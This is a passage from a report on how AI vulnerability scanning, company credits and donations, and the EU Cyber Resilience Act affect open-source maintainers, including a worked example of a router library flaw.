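On 8 October Anthropic turned its scanning into a service, OSS-Scanner, which regularly scans projects and sends them the model's findings without any human check. Anthropic says the bottleneck is a shortage of people to validate findings (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Cornelißen objects in *OSS Scanner* (2026) that this approach solves Anthropic's problem, and that whether it solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have.

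The terms are fairly considerate of maintainers. The service scans only projects that sign up, and their maintainers can pause it, leave, or tell it what to test and how to rate severity. Anthropic normally makes a flaw public after 90 days, but that deadline doesn't apply to unchecked findings. In a trial, professional testers examined 97 findings, from 48 projects, that an early version had rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known, and one wrong. Only five of the 45 findings in curl's first batch were vulnerabilities, but the scanner had rated nearly all of the batch low. The service therefore looks more useful to a project that asks only for serious findings.

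According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for established, security-critical projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This requirement makes sense because unverified reports would overwhelm a project that can't keep up. But it also means the service does little for a lone, tired maintainer like xz's.

Google has offered a similar service, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016, and Anthropic borrowed its eligibility rules. OSS-Fuzz finds bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of odd inputs. In October 2025, Google reported that CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, all reviewed by people first. OpenAI launched a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*. It later began Daybreak, which Epoch AI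 counts among the investments in finding flaws. OpenAI gives vetted security teams access to its strongest tools, much as Anthropic does.

### What the companies pay

Most of the support comes as credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models.

| Support | Who pays | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | up to $100 million | credits for partners and others with access |
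| Donations in April 2026 | Anthropic | $4 million | money: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | Anthropic | $35 million | credits for groups that secure open-source projects |
| Joint pledge to Alpha-Omega | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft with GitHub, OpenAI | $12.5 million | money for grants, tools and training |
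| Free subscriptions | Anthropic | about $1,200 per maintainer | six months of a $200-a-month plan |

Alpha-Omega is a fund within the Linux Foundation that has paid for security work in open-source projects for about four years. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, contributed $2.5 million of the new money. It says the aim is to help projects keep up with the vulnerabilities that AI models report, so the funders are partly paying to relieve projects of work that their own products create. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* names five contributors, and five equal shares would be $2.5 million each. Anthropic's April donation to Alpha-Omega and its parent foundation was also $2.5 million, so the two rows may count some of the same money.

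About 3% of Anthropic's own commitments in the first three rows is money. Credits can pay for a scan or a draft patch, but not for an hour of a maintainer's time. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) says that "Credits are not maintainers" and that they help projects that already have people to run the model. Credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value if it sells use of its models at a profit. In April, Anthropic did not say how much of the credit was for open-source work and how much was for companies like Apple and Google.

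Some of the money has also gone into finding more flaws. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* credits Anthropic's donation with making the foundation's scanning programme possible. The foundation had found earlier Mythos-based scans of two of its projects specific and well reasoned. The August fund is better balanced between finding and fixing flaws. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the fund's grants will support patching live flaws, automating scanning and patching in ways that others can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack.

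### Measuring the sums against the work

There seems to be no sound estimate of what maintaining critical packages costs each year. The best-known figure is from Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), which estimates that writing the world's widely used open-source code again would cost about $4 billion. That is the cost of producing the code once, so it is little help in estimating upkeep.

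If a skilled maintainer costs $150,000 for a year of 1,800 hours, the $4 million donation would pay for about 27 years of work. Curl's team took between 1.5 and 12 hours to assess a report, so at that rate Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take roughly 4 to 34 years to assess. The donation could therefore cover most or all of the assessment, but probably not the repairs as well. It went to a few foundations, not to the 680 projects that received the reports.

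Ordinary upkeep is a larger, recurring expense. Paying for one hour of work a week on each of the roughly 6,500 heavily downloaded npm packages with a single maintainer would cost about $28 million a year, more than twice the whole joint pledge, and npm is only one registry. Many of these packages need less than an hour a week and others need far more, so the true figure could be quite different.

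### Whose priorities, and for how long

Anthropic has a strong but incomplete case for Glasswing. The flaws existed before its models found them, attackers will have similar models soon, and a maintainer is better off hearing about a flaw from Anthropic than from an attacker. But a report protects users only once they have installed a fix, and thousands of reported flaws are still unfixed as the 6 to 12 months run out. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Their request makes sense if hurried work on minor flaws delays repairs to serious ones, and the overstated severity ratings make such delays more likely.

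The companies also decide what their help is for, and they direct most of it to security, because their models do well there and a security disaster would hurt them. Anthropic says that much of its own infrastructure relies on open-source code, and it has promised to scan any package it adopts. None of the large sums is meant for reading pull requests, training newcomers or dealing with bug reports, which take up much of a maintainer's week.

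Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds projects differently. The federally funded agency began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund and had put more than €20 million into about 60 projects by the end of 2024. Projects propose work they think they need, and the agency pays them in money for agreed results. In 2023 it gave the GNOME desktop €1 million for work that included accessibility and security. It has also started a fellowship that pays individual maintainers for continuing work, including reviewing. The agency has no product to sell to the projects and doesn't add to their bug reports. But its yearly spending is small compared with the companies' credits, applications take energy that tired volunteers may not have, and a new government could cut its budget.

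Company support can disappear faster than that. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complying meant switching both models off for every customer. Its other models were unaffected. The restrictions ended 18 days later (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Before that, Mythos 5 had come back for selected US organisations while Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

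Few open-source projects were using Mythos 5 three days after its release, so the interruption probably did little harm. A similar interruption would do more harm to a project that relied on such a model to check every release, especially if its maintainers lived in several countries.

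## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: legal duties for makers and stewards

Anthropic can change or end its support for open-source projects at any time, but legal duties last longer. The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, wherever its maker is based. Anyone who sells such a product in the EU will be responsible for the security of everything in it, including free libraries written by volunteers.

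### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under the Act, a manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The product may be free, but the manufacturer must supply it "in the course of a commercial activity". The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, list signs of such activity, including charging for the software, charging more for support than it costs to provide, using a free program to sell other services, and collecting donations that exceed costs with the aim of making a profit.

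Open-source software is exempt from these rules if its makers don't monetise it. This holds even when companies build it into their products, and sponsorship from those companies doesn't by itself end the exemption. Non-profit organisations are also exempt if they spend any surplus on their non-profit aims. Hosting code for others doesn't count as selling it, so sites like GitHub and registries like npm don't fall under these rules for hosting it.

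Several of curl's maintainers earn income from support contracts, which are harder to classify. The recitals treat support sold at a profit as a possible sign of commercial activity. The Commission's July 2026 guidance is more lenient. According to Open Source For You, paid support doesn't automatically make a project commercial under the guidance if the software stays freely available, but selling an enterprise edition does. On that reading, curl probably doesn't count as commercial. But the guidance is non-binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, so a court could decide differently.

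### What a steward must do

The Act also creates the role of open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and ensures its viability. Foundations can be stewards, and so can companies that publish free software, as Shopify may be for Tailwind CSS. A steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, so an individual volunteer can't be one, even if they do all the upkeep. Many npm packages with a single maintainer therefore probably have no steward.

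| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Build the product to the Act's requirements and sell it without known exploitable flaws | Write a security policy that encourages safe development and proper handling of flaws |
| Updates | Free security updates, normally for at least five years | No duty |
| Other people's components | Check them, report flaws to their maintainers and share fixes | No duty |
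| Flaws that attackers are using | Report them to the authorities | Report them as far as it takes part in the development |
| Severe security incidents | Report those that affect the product | Report those that affect systems it provides for the development |
| Proof | Technical file, declaration and CE marking (the maker's sign that a product meets EU rules) | Show the policy to authorities on request; no CE marking |
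| Largest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

Authorities can order a steward to correct a breach but can't fine the steward. Because of a drafting mistake, the Act originally exempted stewards only from the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of its article on penalties, while the fines for failing to report exploited flaws are in paragraph 2. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended the exemption to paragraph 2. This change also protects small manufacturers from fines if they miss the first reporting deadline.

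An organisation can be a steward for one project and a manufacturer for another. The Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper* announced new advice on these dual roles and on how to decide an organisation's status for each project. OpenSSL may need that advice, because its Foundation resembles a steward while its Corporation sells support.

### Reporting has begun, but most duties have not

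The Act came into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the remaining main duties begin on 11 December 2027. The timetable was unchanged as of 7 December 2026 (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September.

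The start date for stewards' reporting is less clear. On the Act's wording, stewards have until December 2027, because the only reporting rules that the Act brought forward are in its article on manufacturers, and the stewards' duty is in a different article. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the stewards' duty beside the manufacturers' without giving it a separate start date.

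Because the Act's duties start on different dates, a company that discovers attackers using a flaw in a library must now tell the authorities and its affected customers, but the Act doesn't require it to tell the library's maintainer until December 2027. The article on fines doesn't apply until then either, so a company that fails to report in the meantime seems to risk little under the Act.

There is little experience of reporting so far. ENISA runs a single online platform for all the notifications. The platform was not yet available on 3 September, eight days before companies needed it (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*), but it was running by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Nobody seems to have published how many notifications have arrived. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's assessment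 of the platform are both due by September 2028.

### A flaw in a router

Suppose a company sells home routers that include a small library for reading network addresses. One volunteer maintains the library. A foundation hosts its code and pays an engineer to work on it part-time. A contributor had a coding agent make the library faster, and the volunteer merged the change without noticing that it let attackers take over any device using it. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, the company learns that criminals are breaking into its routers this way. It must then:

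1. send an early warning through ENISA's platform by 9 a.m. on Tuesday;
2. send a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, describing the flaw and what customers can do about it;
3. tell affected customers about the flaw and how to protect themselves;
4. report the flaw to the volunteer, fix it in the routers without delay, and share any fix it has written;
5. send a final report within 14 days of the fix becoming available.

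The company keeps these duties even though an agent wrote the code. However, the flaw alone doesn't prove that the company broke the law, because the Act forbids selling products with *known* exploitable flaws. The company risks a fine if it missed the deadlines, left the routers unrepaired or was careless in choosing the library.

The Act doesn't specify how careful the company had to be. Its recitals suggest checking that a component receives regular security updates, checking public databases for known flaws, or running extra security tests, depending on the risk. This library would have passed the first two checks. So would xz Utils just before Andres Freund published his discovery, since its new maintainer was releasing versions regularly. Only testing or reading the code offered much chance of catching either problem.

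The foundation must have a security policy and show it to the authorities if they ask. It must also report the attacks, because its engineer takes part in the development. If it just hosted the code, it would have to report only severe incidents on its own systems, such as an intruder altering the library there. It faces no fine in either case.

The volunteer has no duties under the Act. They can report the flaw to the authorities, use the company's fix, write a better one or do nothing. But if they sold an enterprise edition of the library, they would be its manufacturer and would have to provide buyers with security updates.

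The Act also places no duties on people who contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for, even if an agent wrote the code or nobody read it. A project's own rules, like the Linux kernel's sign-off, may be stricter. Deliberate sabotage would be a matter for criminal law.

The company that supplied the agent probably has no duties under the Act for this flaw. If it sells the agent as a program, it is that program's manufacturer and must keep it secure, but the flaw is in the library, not the agent. If an attacker had exploited a fault in the agent to plant the flaw, the supplier might have to report that fault. Otherwise, a claim against the supplier would have to rest on a contract or general liability law, and the router company and the volunteer may have no contract with it.

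Customers who suffer harm can claim compensation under a separate EU directive on defective products, but not under the Cyber Resilience Act itself. The directive makes manufacturers liable even when they were not at fault, and it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). It excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a customer would claim against the router company and not the volunteer.

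### More fixes, more reports and more questions

The duty to share fixes is the Act's most useful provision for maintainers. A company that repairs a flaw in its own copy of a library must now share the repair, so the maintainer and the library's other users can benefit. Maintainers could use the help, since they have fixed few of the flaws that Anthropic reported. The duty covers only security fixes, so companies can still keep other improvements in a private copy, as de Icaza's team does with its changes to Godot.

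The provision also discourages free riding a little. Companies don't have to pay maintainers, but repairing an abandoned library privately for five years could cost a company more than helping its maintainer keep working.

Maintainers will probably also receive more reports. Companies must notify the authorities only about flaws that attackers are exploiting, but they must tell maintainers about any vulnerability they identify in a component. The EU's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, even if an attack would be impractical. A cautious legal department with an AI scanner might therefore pass on everything the scanner finds. Most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl turned out to be ordinary bugs. If a hundred companies found the same flaw in a library, each would have to report it unless the company could see that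 the maintainer already knew.

The Act doesn't require volunteers to read these reports. If curl's maintainers close their inbox again in July 2028, companies will still have to send reports. Each manufacturer must also keep a machine-readable list of a product's components, but the list only has to include those the product uses directly. A library like xz, which is often a dependency of another component, could be missing from the list even though the manufacturer is responsible for it.

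Many companies will ask maintainers for proof that their libraries are safe, as happened before the Act. In January 2022 Daniel Stenberg published an email in which a large company that had no contract with him demanded answers to a list of security questions within 24 hours. If a thousand manufacturers each sent the maintainer of a widely used library one 15-minute questionnaire a year, answering them would take 250 hours, or almost five hours a week. The maintainer may refuse or, as Stenberg did, offer to answer under a paid support contract.

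Under the Act, the Commission may set up voluntary programmes for attesting the security of open-source software, and manufacturers could start or pay for an attestation themselves. One attestation could replace many questionnaires, but someone would have to renew it as the library changed, and agents make libraries change faster. A company that doesn't want to depend on a volunteer might instead have an agent write a private replacement for the library. It would still be just as responsible for that code, but nobody outside the company would be looking for flaws in it.

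The EU also plans to support software maintenance directly. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) includes an Open Source Maintenance Instrument and a list of critical dependencies, and the Commission will track what share of the listed software receives active support. This funding would help maintainers more than the Act does if it reaches projects with only one maintainer.

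### The foundations and the critics

Open-source foundations opposed the first draft of the Act. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that it could become liable for products that other people built with code it gave away, and the Apache Software Foundation objected that the draft would cover organisations like itself. After Parliament and Council agreed on a revised text that November, ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* described the agreement as a relief for open-source developers. The final Act exempts non-profit development and package registries, which addresses much of what the two foundations feared.

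Since then the foundations have mostly worked on complying. In April 2024 the Apache, Python and Eclipse foundations, among others, announced that they would write common specifications for secure development based on what projects already do. The Eclipse Foundation hosts the working group behind the stewards' white paper. The Linux Foundation has concentrated on training and surveys, including one in 2025 in which most respondents knew little about the Act. Unlike the foundations, lone maintainers have no staff for this work, and some may restrict their projects or turn down money because they wrongly believe that the Act covers them.

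Companies have also won changes. In *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed revisions that make routine security fixes less likely to bring heavy compliance work. This matters for open source too, because fear of such work would discourage companies from installing maintainers' fixes.

Small commercial developers have more to complain about. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes an app developer who calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy", especially five years of free security updates without raising an app's minimum operating system version. The Act lets developers fix only the newest version, provided customers can upgrade to it for free and without paying to change their equipment. This is a real burden for a one-person business, but it falls on someone who sells software, and the alternative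 is to leave customers with the flaws.

### The United States

The United States has no comparable general law. The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making companies liable for insecure software, but not the open-source developers of its components. Congress did not enact the proposal. The government has relied more on what it requires of its own suppliers, and it has loosened those requirements. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the rule that federal agencies must collect a standard security declaration from software suppliers, and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

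An American company that sells routers in Europe has to follow the Act there. If it uses the same software everywhere, its American customers will get the same fixes, and so will the maintainers of the libraries in that software.
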